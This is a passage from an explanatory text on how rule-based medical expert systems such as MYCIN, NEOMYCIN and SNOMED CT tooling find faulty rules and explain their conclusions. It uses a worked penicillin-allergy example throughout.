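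A clinic might begin with Ana's case and the rule that put cephalexin out of reach. Later a surgeon wants to give cefazolin to Ben, who also has a penicillin allergy, and the allergist approves because cefazolin's side chain differs from that of every penicillin. Later still, Carla turns out to have reacted to cefazolin itself. The rules now look like this:

```
if the patient is allergic to penicillins
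and the drug is a cephalosporin:                 withhold   (Ana)
    except if the drug is cefazolin:             allow      (Ben)
        except if the patient has
        reacted to cefazolin:                    withhold   (Carla)
```

The engine works down through the exceptions, and the last rule that applies gives the conclusion. Ana's result does not change, because Ben's exception covers only cefazolin.

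Each correction is quick and safe because the allergist doesn't have to decide whether F5 is true in general. But the general error remains. If the clinic should give cephalosporins to nearly all of these patients, the program will keep withholding each drug until someone notices the mistake for that drug. Richards gives the example of a program that classifies animals. It starts with the rule that an animal with black spots is a leopard. After an expert corrects its classification of a toad, it in effect defines a leopard as an animal with black spots and no short back legs. The expert could have made the original leopard rule more specific, but the method doesn't require it.

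Pacific Knowledge Systems offers the method commercially and logs what its users do. At a large private pathology practice with laboratories in Australia and Asia, pathologists added 16,558 rules to seven knowledge bases in 29 months, during which the software interpreted 6,302,456 cases. They spent 353 hours adding the rules, or 77 seconds a rule, and added about one rule for every 380 cases. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) reports, from the company's logs, that experts keep adding rules for years and that adding one remains quick however large or old the knowledge base is.

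These times are far shorter than the four hours per rule that SACON's developers needed. But those four hours included formulating knowledge that nobody had written down, while a pathologist makes one decision about a case already on the screen. The logs also can't show whether the rules were right, or how the same pathologists would have managed with an ordinary rule editor. Pathology suits the method because specialists read reports as part of their job and so see the program's errors. When a doctor overrides an allergy alert, by contrast, nobody asks which rule was at fault.

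Outside pathology, use of the method has depended heavily on individual people. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* lists the known cases of routine use and reports that in all but one, a key person who already had direct experience of the method promoted it.

### Smallest sets of responsible statements

Large medical vocabularies need a different tool, because a wrong conclusion may rest on any of several hundred thousand statements written by many people. SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary of clinical terms that hospitals use to code diagnoses and procedures. It defines many of its terms in logic, so an engine can work out which are special cases of others. From the January 2005 release, which contained 379,704 such statements, the engine derived that amputation of a finger was a kind of amputation of the hand, and also of the upper limb. A search for patients who had lost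 a hand would have included those who had lost only a finger.

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn (2008), in *Debugging Snomed ct Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, explain the error with a small model of it. "Finger structure" means the finger or anything in it, and "hand structure" means the hand or anything in it. Four statements are enough to produce the wrong conclusion:

- An amputation of the finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
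- An amputation of the hand is an amputation whose site is a hand structure.
- Every finger structure is a part of the hand.
- Every part of the hand is a hand structure.

The site of a finger amputation is a finger structure, which is a part of the hand and therefore a hand structure. By definition, the operation is then an amputation of the hand, which is wrong. The same reasoning correctly concludes that an injury to the finger is an injury to the hand. Deleting the statement that a finger structure is a part of the hand, or the statement that a part of the hand is a hand structure, would remove the error about amputation but also lose the correct conclusion about injuries. It is better to rewrite the two definitions of amputation so that they refer to the entire finger and the entire hand.

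If any one of these four statements were removed, the wrong conclusion would no longer follow. Logicians who work on such vocabularies call a set like this a justification, although it gives no reason to believe the statements in it. The simplest way to find one is to test the statements in turn, removing each permanently if the conclusion still follows without it and otherwise putting it back. For "cephalexin is contraindicated for Ana", this takes eleven tests and leaves F2, F4, F5, R1 and R2. An expert can then use the questions from the earlier search to find which of these five statements is false.

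Testing one statement at a time is too slow for SNOMED CT. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn tried two improvements. The first splits the statements into halves and tests whether either half alone gives the conclusion. If so, the program discards the other half. If not, it searches each half while keeping the other. The second collects the relevant statements first. The program starts from "amputation of finger", adds the statements that apply to that term, then those that apply to the terms they mention, and so on. The researchers proved that the resulting collection always contains every smallest set of statements that gives the conclusion.

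| Method | Statements to search | Time to explain the amputation error |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 379,704 | Unfinished after 24 hours |
| Halving | 379,704 | 26 minutes |
| Collecting first, then halving | 57 | About half a second |

In a sample of 27,477 conclusions from the same release, finding one smallest set took about a second on average. The sets had seven statements on average and 36 at most, and 78% had ten or fewer, so a person could read them. Once the program had collected the relevant statements, testing them one at a time was slightly faster on average than halving.

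Some conclusions have several smallest sets, and a repair has to break all of them. This was true of nearly a third of the sampled SNOMED CT conclusions. It is also true of Ana's contraindication if a nurse has entered her cephalosporin allergy directly as F9:

- F2, F4, F5, R1 and R2
- F4, F9 and R2

These sets are the ones in de Kleer's label for the same conclusion, except that they also include the rules. His module keeps its sets up to date, while the SNOMED CT software computes one only when someone asks for it. A conclusion can have exponentially many smallest sets, so listing them all is sometimes impossible. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives algorithms that avoid listing them. One algorithm finds the statements that belong to every set by removing each statement on its own and checking whether the conclusion disappears. Others find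 all the statements that belong to at least one set.

Deleting any statement common to every set is certain to remove the conclusion, but the deleted statement may be true. For Ana, the common statements are F4 (cephalexin is a cephalosporin) and R2 (patients should not receive drugs from a class they are allergic to), and both are true. Deleting R2 would clear cephalexin for her, but it would also remove the rule's protection for every patient. If the allergist is right that cephalexin is safe for Ana, the false statements are F5 and F9, each of which appears in only one set. The software can reduce twelve statements to six, but only someone who knows the subject can tell which of the six are false.

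Deletion is also a crude repair, even when it removes the right statement. An editor can instead weaken a statement by replacing it with one that claims less, and *Axiom Pinpointing* (2020) treats deletion as the extreme case of this. For example, F5 could be weakened by limiting it to drugs with the same side chain.

Most of the available tools are either "black-box" or "glass-box". Chen and colleagues explain that black-box tools use an existing engine unchanged, and only to check whether a conclusion follows, so they work with any engine for a monotonic logic. Glass-box tools change the engine so that it outputs the responsible statements itself. Few of these exist, because programmers have to write new code and switch off the optimisations that make engines fast. A more successful approach for SNOMED CT's kind of logic is to translate the engine's possible steps into one large formula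 and give it to a SAT solver, a program that tests whether such formulas can be true. The survey *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019) includes one of these tools, BEACON. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT OWL Reference Set Specification*, SNOMED CT's logical definitions now come in OWL, a standard language for such statements, which many general tools can read.

These methods do not carry over directly to R3, because they assume that adding statements never cancels a conclusion. F1, F7 and R3 on their own make cephalexin a candidate for Ana, although the full knowledge base rules it out. A program that looked for the smallest set of statements behind "cephalexin is a candidate" would therefore explain a conclusion that the full knowledge base does not support. The program can still explain contraindications, which depend only on R1 and R2.

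### Wrong facts about patients

In the worked example, the allergist probably said that Ana was allergic to penicillins only because her record listed the allergy. Most such entries are wrong. Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, that about one in ten hospital patients has a penicillin allergy on record, and that fewer than one in ten of these records reflects a clinically significant allergy. Many of the records go back to a childhood rash, an upset stomach or something a relative said, and have stayed in the patient's file unchecked for decades. The entry may contain only "rash" or "unknown", with no date or severity.

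F2 is therefore at least as suspect as F5, and if both are false, correcting one can hide the other. If the allergist answers no to the third question, the search ends at F2, the clinic deletes it, and cephalexin returns to Ana's list along with amoxicillin. This resolves the complaint, but nobody has asked about F5, which still rules out cephalexin for every other patient with a penicillin allergy on record. Someone has to run the search again on one of those patients to find the error in F5.

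Even an expert needs a careful history, often skin tests, and then a supervised dose of the drug to answer the question about F2. Hospitals have too few allergists to do this for everyone, so pharmacists and other doctors increasingly assess patients with a simple score. The best known, PEN-FAST, came from a study of more than 600 adults. It identifies low-risk patients who can take a supervised dose without skin tests, and Elkhalifa and colleagues put the rate of reactions in this group below 1%. In a later Asian study, the score still identified non-allergic patients well, but it separated allergic from non-allergic patients only moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

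A false allergy entry leads doctors to choose second-line drugs, with more infections and longer hospital stays, but nobody can point to the moment when it did harm. Wrongly recording a patient as not allergic is rare, but it may cause a severe reaction minutes after a dose. Elkhalifa and colleagues warn that software trained on existing records would learn to call too many people allergic, which is safe but of little use, while software trained to remove as many entries as possible would be dangerous unless its designers set explicit limits on risk.

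When a test shows that Ana is not allergic, the clinic should replace F2 with a fact that she took amoxicillin under supervision on a given date and did not react. Deleting F2 would be enough for the program to offer her amoxicillin, but without a record of the test, a nurse who later finds the old allergy in a letter from another hospital could reasonably enter it again.

Software can already do much of the work that leads up to a correction. One hospital used a neural network to pick out low-risk inpatients during routine care, and other programs search clinic letters for details missing from the allergy field. If the entry and the letters disagree, the review suggests treating the entry as a hypothesis and the letters as evidence for or against it. For example, a program might find that a patient listed as allergic took amoxicillin without trouble during an earlier admission, and propose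 downgrading the entry.

Elkhalifa and colleagues' review treats whether such a program may make the change itself as a question of governance as much as technology. They would not let a language model's summary alter an allergy entry unless the summary links to the original record and a clinician signs off, because these models sometimes produce fluent but false accounts, especially when a record contains little information. They also report that early projects did better when they paired software that finds candidates with a named clinician responsible for the allergy record than when they relied on alerts alone. Most published studies use old records from a single hospital and measure how well the software classifies patients, so there is little evidence yet on whether patients get better treatment.

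## Explaining a conclusion: why, how and why not

An expert looking for a wrong statement already thinks that a conclusion is false, but a doctor reading the program's advice usually doesn't know whether it is right and has to decide whether to follow it. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the MYCIN group therefore made it a design requirement that the program give physicians enough information about its reasoning to make that decision.

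Software can build an explanation from support records in three steps:

1. The software looks up the record of the conclusion and prints the rule in English.
2. For each condition of the rule, it checks whether somebody entered the fact or the engine derived it.
3. It marks an entered fact as entered, and goes back to step 1 for a derived one.

The explanation of "cephalexin is contraindicated for Ana" ends after two rules and three facts. Nobody has to write explanatory text about cephalexin in advance.

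### MYCIN's history tree

Doctors ask about more than finished conclusions. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, listed the kinds of question that such a program should be able to answer:

- How did it make a certain decision?
- How did it use a piece of information?
- What did it decide about some part of the problem?
- Why did it not use a certain piece of information?
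- Why did it fail to make a certain decision?
- Why did it need a certain piece of information?
- Why did it not need a certain piece of information?
- How will it find out a certain piece of information?
- What is it doing now?

Several of these concern steps that the program skipped or has not yet taken, while a support record covers only steps that succeeded. MYCIN therefore kept a fuller record, the history tree, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe in detail. Each node of the tree is a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism. The node lists the question MYCIN put to the physician, if any, and the rules it tried, with the reason for each failure. A goal that arose from trying a rule sits one level down. Part of a tree looks like this, in simplified form:

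```
goal: identity of organism 1
      asked question 7; rule 9 failed; rule 3 succeeded

    goal: gram stain of organism 1
          asked question 11

    goal: category of organism 1
          rule 37 succeeded

        goal: did the patient catch the infection in hospital?
              asked question 15
```

The physician could move around this tree with two commands. WHY climbs from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW descends from a statement to the evidence for it. In the published dialogue, MYCIN has just asked question 15, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician wants to know the reason for the question:

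1. The physician types WHY. MYCIN first spells out how it has interpreted the command, since a bare "why" can mean several things. It then explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and displays rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of gut bacteria.
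2. The physician types WHY again and moves up another level. The category will help determine the organism's identity, through rule 3.
3. The physician types HOW with the number of the condition about oxygen. MYCIN moves down and cites rule 27, which gave evidence of 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 for growth only without it.
4. The physician does the same for the gram stain. MYCIN answers "You said so" and cites question 11.

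When the physician first asked WHY, rule 37 had not yet produced anything, so it had no support record. MYCIN built its explanation from the goal and the rule it was trying to use. The explanation also let the physician see what the answer would change before giving it.

MYCIN's explanations were in readable English because its rules were built from a library of 60 components, each with an English template. The program translated a rule by filling in the templates, so an expert could add a rule built from the same components without writing a description of it. The engine was harder to describe. The group wrote a small program, called a specialist, for each type of question, and built into it the information it needed about how the engine worked. If a programmer later changed how the engine skipped rules, the specialists would have kept describing the old behaviour until someone changed them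 too.

Physicians could also type questions in English, which MYCIN matched against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of some 1,400 words. Scott and colleagues call these techniques crude, but they were good enough because the vocabulary of infectious disease is so specific.

### Explaining why a conclusion is missing

In another example, the physician asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus for organism 1. MYCIN had never drawn a conclusion about streptococcus, so there was none to look up. Instead, it searched for every rule that could have concluded that the organism was streptococcus and found only rule 33. It then offered to explain why that rule had not succeeded. The second condition of rule 33 requires a round organism, and MYCIN had already established that this one was not round, so it had never tried the rule. When the physician asked why the organism was not round, MYCIN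 replied that it was definitely rod-shaped, which excludes every other shape.

Answering a "why not" question resembles the search for a missing statement in the previous section, except that the software reports which conditions failed when the engine tested them, and nobody judges whether those conditions are true in the world.

A rule can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the patient. When a physician asked why MYCIN had not used rule 112, it answered that the rule would have led to circular reasoning, and offered to print the chain of rules involved. The chain had four rules and required the organism's identity in order to find that identity. If a question rested on a mistake, the specialist corrected it. A physician who asked why MYCIN had not concluded that the organism was *E. coli*, when it had, was told how it had reached that conclusion.

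### The drug choice that MYCIN couldn't explain

MYCIN could explain why it listed *E. coli* as a possible cause of infection, but at first it could not explain why it chose a particular drug. Its diagnoses came from rules, while ordinary program code chose the treatment. The comparison is useful because the same people built both parts for the same physicians.

MYCIN's drug selection was hard to explain partly because of the task itself. The program had to find the best drug for each likely organism and also keep the number of drugs low, usually to no more than two, and these aims often conflict. Clancey, in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, writes that the group kept patching the code to handle special cases, until its members were losing track of how any change would affect the advice. Keeping records for later explanations became harder, and the logic was too confusing to explain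 anyway, so the group decided to start again.

Mathematical scoring was one option, but the group wanted criteria that physicians would recognise as their own, and rules alone were a poor fit for comparing combinations. Clancey's solution was to separate the medical criteria from the procedure that applies them:

1. **Rank.** For each organism, the program starts with a list of drugs that work against it. Rules then sort the list into first, second and third choices. One rule, for example, makes a drug a third choice if the organism grown from the patient's sample appears to resist it.
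2. **Propose.** The program puts together combinations in a fixed order: one first-choice drug, then two first choices, then a first and a second choice, then a first and a third, and so on.
3. **Test.** It checks that the proposal covers all the most likely organisms, then that no two drugs belong to the same class. The last test covers the patient's allergies, age, pregnancy and other contraindications. It comes last because its rules take the most computing.

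The first proposal to pass all the tests becomes the recommendation. The program gave acceptable advice for more than 100 stored meningitis cases.

At each step, the program noted any criterion that counted for or against a drug. To explain a prescription, it collected these notes and put them in a logical order. For example, it prescribed chloramphenicol against *E. coli* because the drug was a treatment of choice for *E. coli* in meningitis, the organism was sensitive to it, and the patient had no contraindications. Chloramphenicol was also part of the combination that covered all the organisms with the fewest drugs.

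The choice became explainable because each step applied criteria that a physician would recognise, and the program recorded the result. This did not require writing everything as rules, since the procedure that proposes combinations was still ordinary code. Clancey acknowledges that the problem was small, with fewer than 50 drugs, fewer than 25 criteria and one basic question to answer. Kastmer and Weiss, in *A Precedence Scheme for Selection and Explanation of Therapies*, put more of the choice into rules. Their program for herpes infections of the eye used rules about which treatments take precedence over others, and they report that this made the choices easier to explain automatically.

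### Two answers to "why not this drug?"

MYCIN could leave a drug out of a prescription in two ways, and the published dialogues show one of each. In the first, a physician asks why MYCIN did not suggest penicillin for a staphylococcus infection. MYCIN answers that it was not definite that the organism was sensitive to penicillin, and that other treatments were more certain to work. On request, it lists those treatments, four single drugs and two combinations. It also shows that penicillin is a treatment of choice for this organism in meningitis. MYCIN eliminated penicillin when it ranked the drugs, before it checked for contraindications such as allergy.

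The second dialogue is about ampicillin with gentamicin for *E. coli*. No criterion had ruled this combination out. MYCIN calls it a plausible choice but says that the best therapy did not include it. It then invites the physician to propose a complete treatment for the patient's four suspected organisms and compares the two:

| Organism | Physician's treatment | MYCIN's treatment |
|---|---|---|
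| Staphylococcus | Gentamicin (2nd choice) | Gentamicin (2nd choice) |
| *E. coli* | Ampicillin with gentamicin (1st) | Chloramphenicol (1st) |
| *Klebsiella* | Gentamicin (3rd) | Chloramphenicol with gentamicin (1st) |
| *Pseudomonas* | Gentamicin (2nd) | Gentamicin (2nd) |

The physician had left *Pseudomonas* untreated, but MYCIN's output showed that the physician's gentamicin would cover it anyway. Both treatments use two drugs, so MYCIN compares the ranks of the drugs. It counts the physician's treatment as a first and a third choice because gentamicin is only a third choice against *Klebsiella*. Its own treatment counts as a first and a second choice, which comes earlier in the fixed order of proposals.

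The penicillin answer depends on one uncertain fact, which a physician could settle with a laboratory test. The ampicillin answer depends on how the program ranks whole treatments, so no single fact about ampicillin would change it. A physician might reasonably disagree with that ranking, and Clancey writes that the group expected users who disagreed to reject the advice.

MYCIN could report that a criterion had ruled a drug out, but it couldn't explain why another criterion had not applied. Physicians tended to type short questions such as "Why ampicillin?", which were too vague for the program.

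### Why not cephalexin for Ana?

Ana's program doesn't rank drugs, so it can give only the first kind of answer. When a doctor asks why cephalexin is not a candidate, the software finds the only rule that could have made it one, R3, and reports what happened to each of its conditions:

```
Cephalexin is not a candidate for Ana, because R3 failed:
    Ana has strep throat                             holds (F1)
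    cephalexin treats strep throat                   holds (F7)
    cephalexin is not shown to be contraindicated    fails, because

    cephalexin is contraindicated for Ana (R2), because
        cephalexin is a cephalosporin (F4), and
        Ana is allergic to cephalosporins (R1), because
            Ana is allergic to penicillins (F2), and
            penicillins cross-react with cephalosporins (F5)
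```

This is complete, but a doctor with a patient in the room has little time to read it. *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (Darlington, 2008) cites research that found users had difficulty understanding expert systems' explanations. MYCIN's explanations, by contrast, showed too little at a time. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) point out that users had to ask for all the rules to see the whole line of reasoning, and that the answers took no account of who was asking.

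A version for the clinician could be:

> Ana's record lists a penicillin allergy, and the program assumes that penicillins cross-react with cephalosporins. The record lists no reaction to a cephalosporin. The remaining candidate is clindamycin.

The shorter version leaves out the conditions that hold and the fact that cephalexin is a cephalosporin, which a doctor knows. It keeps F5 because a doctor is most likely to dispute that statement. "Ana is allergic to cephalosporins" would be shorter, but it would present the program's own inference as part of her medical history. The second sentence of the shorter version prevents this. The software can't get that sentence from the support record for the contraindication, so it has to check separately whether anyone entered a cephalosporin allergy.

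A version for Ana could be:

> Your record lists a penicillin allergy. Cephalexin can cause a reaction in some people with that allergy, so the program did not offer it. If you aren't sure that you are allergic to penicillin, or if you have taken cephalexin before, please tell your doctor.

Her version doesn't mention classes of drugs. The software couldn't have produced the last sentence of her version from the derivation. A person had to write it, knowing that many recorded penicillin allergies are wrong and that Ana may be the only one who can say where hers came from. The phrase "in some people" is also more cautious than R1, which has no exceptions.

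Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested ways to shorten explanations in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*. They showed 99 people examples of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, with explanations of how a set of rules had classified them. The participants then classified new examples without help. Some had seen full explanations, while others had seen versions that grouped details together (such as "water or mud" for the habitat), left out irrelevant details, or did both.

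People who had seen explanations with grouped details classified more accurately than those who had seen full explanations. People whose explanations also left out irrelevant details were more accurate and faster. Leaving details out without grouping the rest did not significantly improve performance, and none of the versions made people significantly more confident. The overall effect on accuracy was only just significant (p = 0.049), and learning an invented rule about cacti is a different task from deciding whether to accept medical advice.

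Saribatur and colleagues call a detail irrelevant to a set of cases if the simplified rules without it still give matching conclusions in every case in the set. If a clinic used Ana's program only for strep throat and listed only drugs that treat it, the first two conditions of R3 would always hold, and the explanation could drop them. If the clinic started using the program for ear infections too, those conditions would matter again.

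### When the reason is that nothing was found

The explanation for cephalexin ends in facts that people entered. Clindamycin is a candidate only because the engine found nothing against it, which is harder to explain. The simplest software would stop at "clindamycin is not shown to be contraindicated" and give no reason.

One tool that goes further is s(CASP), an engine for answer set programming, a family of logic languages that use negation as failure. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, explain that it generates a second set of rules which spell out how each conclusion can fail. It does this in two steps:

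1. A conclusion fails only if every rule that could produce it fails.
2. A rule fails if, for every way of filling in its variables, at least one condition fails.

R2 is the only rule about contraindications, so the generated rule is that a drug is not shown to be contraindicated if, for every class, either the patient has no known allergy to it or the drug is not known to belong to it. The engine can now prove this like any other statement, and the proof serves as the explanation. In the style of s(CASP), it would look roughly like this:

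```
Clindamycin is a candidate for Ana, because
    Ana has strep throat, and
    clindamycin treats strep throat, and
    there is no evidence that clindamycin is contraindicated, because
        there is no evidence that clindamycin is a penicillin, and
        there is no evidence that clindamycin is a cephalosporin, and
        there is no evidence that Ana is allergic to any other class
```

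A doctor who reads the last line can check it by asking Ana whether she has ever reacted to another antibiotic. The output "clindamycin: candidate" alone would not have prompted that question. When the knowledge base explicitly states that something is false, the tool uses different wording, "it is not the case that". The doctor could therefore tell an allergy ruled out by Ana's supervised test dose from one that nobody has asked about.

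Arias and colleagues tried generating explanations with a program that holds nearly 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. For one patient, the program chose an ACE inhibitor, a common heart drug, because of the stage of the disease and a measurement of how well the heart was pumping. The explanation also included the lack of evidence of pregnancy or a history of angioedema (a dangerous swelling), either of which would have ruled the drug out. It listed two kinds of drug that the program had discarded because they were incompatible with the choice. Producing explanations slowed the program by at most 15%, on a run of about a third of a second. Users can choose short, medium or long explanations, and can include or hide the "no evidence" lines.

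For the same patient, another tool, xclingo, gave the reasons in favour of the drug but omitted the contraindications, which a doctor most needs to check before prescribing. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of such tools, reports that xclingo can still explain only conclusions that the engine reached.

People often ask why one thing happened and not another. The survey describes a method that answers such questions by looking for a small change to the rules that would have produced the other outcome. In its example, a donkey older than ten is sold unless it is a musician, and no donkey older than 21 may be a musician. When a user asks why a 25-year-old donkey was sold instead of becoming a musician, the explanation gives the rules that led to the sale and the age limit that would have to be removed for the donkey to become a musician.

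The same approach applies to cephalexin. If the doctor takes the general rules and the drug's class as fixed, cephalexin would become a candidate only if F2, the recorded allergy, or F5, the cross-reaction, were removed. The doctor can ask Ana about the allergy and look up the cross-reaction.

Explaining why a solution is the best one is harder. Eiter and colleagues found no method designed specifically for this, although software can instead explain why there is no better solution. Clancey's program compared whole treatments in the 1970s, but only because its designers had built the comparison for that one task.

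### A faithful explanation of a wrong rule

An explanation generated from the engine's record accurately describes what the program did, whether or not the program was right. The explanation of why Ana can't have cephalexin correctly reports each step, even though one of those steps uses F5, which is outdated. Before Kaiser Permanente removed its cephalosporin warning, its software could have attached an equally accurate explanation to every alert.

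Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list four purposes of explanation in medical programs: finding errors, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them. Assuring and persuading users can work against finding errors. A tidy derivation may persuade a doctor to follow a bad rule, especially if the doctor knows too little about the subject to question it. Any reason for believing F5 has to come from outside the derivation.

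Even an explanation's accuracy about the program depends on where its wording comes from. MYCIN translated the rule that the engine had used. In xclingo, programmers can attach their own messages to rules. These messages read better but can go out of date. If an allergist limited R1 to severe reactions but left the old message in place, the explanation would still describe the old rule.

An explanation can also give a false impression of whose reasoning it contains. The physicians who advised on MYCIN's drug selection had supplied an unordered list of factors and were unsure how to resolve conflicts between them. The programmers had imposed the framework whose order of proposals made ampicillin lose to chloramphenicol. Clancey later suggested that his printout of rules, which he had labelled "What Mycin Knows", would be more accurately titled "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe,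 Blum, and Yu know."

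## Justifying the rules themselves

A doctor who learns that F5 kept cephalexin off Ana's list may ask why anyone should believe F5. The doctor won't find a reason in the support record, which ends at F5. Similarly, software can trace a contraindication back to R2, but the knowledge base contains no justification for R2.

William Clancey ran into this at Stanford when he built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. One of his examples is a rule that kept MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. The reason for the rule is a chain of causes:

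1. In a young child, tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth, a process known as chelation.
2. The binding permanently discolours the teeth.
3. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body, so physicians avoid the drug.

MYCIN's rule went straight from the child's age to the ban. The steps in between appeared nowhere in the program, but MYCIN could still give the right advice because they are the same for every child. Experts skip such steps too. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively.

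The chain matters when a case is unusual. A physician who has no other effective drug may have to break the rule, because an infection might kill a child and stained teeth won't. Someone who knows only the rule can't judge whether breaking it is worth the harm. Even the full chain doesn't explain the exact age limit, which is eight in this account and seven in Clancey's *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (1986). The chemistry of chelation doesn't determine which is right.

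### Support, structure and strategy

Clancey studied MYCIN's 400 rules and concluded that three kinds of knowledge were either missing from them or buried in them:

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | For the tetracycline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Why a rule holds | The drug binds to growing teeth and stains them |
| Structure | How findings, diseases and drugs are grouped | Age, like pregnancy, is a fact about the patient that can rule out a drug |
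| Strategy | When to consider a rule | Check contraindications when choosing a treatment, not on first hearing the patient's age |

How much support a rule needs depends on what kind of rule it is. "If the patient is male, he is not pregnant" is common knowledge. Other rules follow from definitions, or identify an organism by its known properties. Clancey thought it enough to point out what each of these rules is based on. Causal rules need more support. In Ana's program, F3 (amoxicillin is a penicillin) is a matter of definition, while F5 depends on what happens in patients' bodies.

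A causal justification has no natural stopping point. Each step in the tetracycline chain rests on smaller steps, which soon lead into the chemistry of molecular bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand. Most people already understand why black teeth are undesirable, so the tetracycline explanation can stop there.

He applied this to a rule that linked a low white blood cell count to infection by *E. coli* and two other bacteria. A low count means weakened immune defences, which let bacteria that normally live in the body, including these three, cause an infection. These general statements explain the rule, but MYCIN's knowledge base contained none of them, nor even the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

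To test the idea, Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It linked the conditions of each rule to a step in the usual course of an infection: the organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient more susceptible. The reader had to fill in the remaining steps.

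*Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) describes a prototype that let users decide how much detail they wanted. Users rated their expertise from 1 to 10. In one example, a user asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. At level 3, the program answered that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. When the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. At level 7, it explained the bone breakdown in terms of cell activity and a chemical messenger. If the knowledge base's builder chose not to spell out the steps behind a rule, the program could store a short written justification with it.

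### Strategy hidden in the order of conditions

The rule about alcoholism had five conditions:

```
if   1. the infection is meningitis, and
     2. there is only circumstantial evidence, and
     3. the meningitis is bacterial, and
     4. the patient is older than 17, and
     5. the patient is an alcoholic,
then the organism may be Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3)
     or E. coli (0.2)
```

Logically, the order of conditions joined by "and" doesn't matter, but MYCIN tested them from top to bottom and tried to settle each one before going on. Conditions 1 and 3 therefore made MYCIN establish that the patient had meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then consider particular bacteria. Condition 4 kept it from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Only condition 5 is evidence about the organism, but all five look alike in the rule.

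This caused trouble in GUIDON. A student suggested that a patient's meningitis came from the bacterium *Neisseria* and gave the patient's age, 34, as a reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, even though MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients aged 15 to 55. The rule had not yet applied because some of its other conditions were unsettled. Those conditions only controlled when MYCIN used the age as evidence, but GUIDON did not distinguish them from the evidence itself.

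The order in which MYCIN tried its rules reflected no strategy. If a student asked why one question came before another, the real reason was often that someone had entered one rule before the other.

Buried knowledge also made the rules harder to edit. Clancey (1981) writes in the abstract of *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that people other than the original authors found MYCIN's rules difficult to modify. A physician who deleted condition 4 as medically irrelevant would not expect the program to start asking about children's drinking. To correct a knowledge-based system by telling it things, people therefore also need to know why each condition is there.

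### NEOMYCIN: the diagnostic procedure as statements

Clancey's remedy was NEOMYCIN, a new version of MYCIN that separated the medical knowledge from the procedure for making a diagnosis and expressed both as explicit statements. Much of the procedure came from Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known as a good teacher, whose classes and interviews Clancey's group recorded. His advice to students contained almost no medicine. For example, he told them to ask general questions early and to consider both the common and the serious causes of a complaint.

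MYCIN's own rules about strategy had mixed such advice with medical facts. One of them gave priority, for a pelvic abscess, to rules that mentioned the Enterobacteriaceae (the gut bacteria) over rules that mentioned another group. The reason was that gut bacteria are the more common cause, but the rule didn't include it. In NEOMYCIN, the same advice takes two kinds of statement:

- The procedure has a rule to pursue the common causes of a disease, followed by a rule to pursue the unusual ones.
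- The medical knowledge records which causes of each disease are common and which are unusual.

The procedure's 75 rules used variables where MYCIN's used disease names, so they applied to every disease in the knowledge base. They were grouped into 29 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis or choosing between competing ones. The rules referred to medical knowledge through about 170 relations, such as "is caused by" and "is a subtype of". When a physician asked the reason for a question about seizures, the program could name the task it was working on and the disease it was testing. Its explanation left out bookkeeping steps.

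Clancey writes that the conversion took many hours of consultation with the original rule authors to work out what their rules meant. The group also tried rewriting the engine in a logic language, but this made the program about ten times slower and the procedure too obscure to read or maintain. They went back to the original engine, wrote only the conditions of the procedure's rules in logic, and compiled those conditions into LISP.

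The separated procedure proved reusable. Clancey's group turned it into a general tool, HERACLES, and used that to build CASTER, which diagnosed faults in iron castings. The procedure's value for teaching is less clear. Clancey noticed that Beckett's best student followed it, and his group was testing a program that inferred students' reasoning from their questions, but the test used simulated students, which were variations of NEOMYCIN.

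NEOMYCIN would not have justified the tetracycline rule either. The group concentrated on strategy and structure, partly because these seemed limited enough to describe completely, whereas Clancey called support a "bottomless pit".

### XPLAIN: deriving the rules from a model

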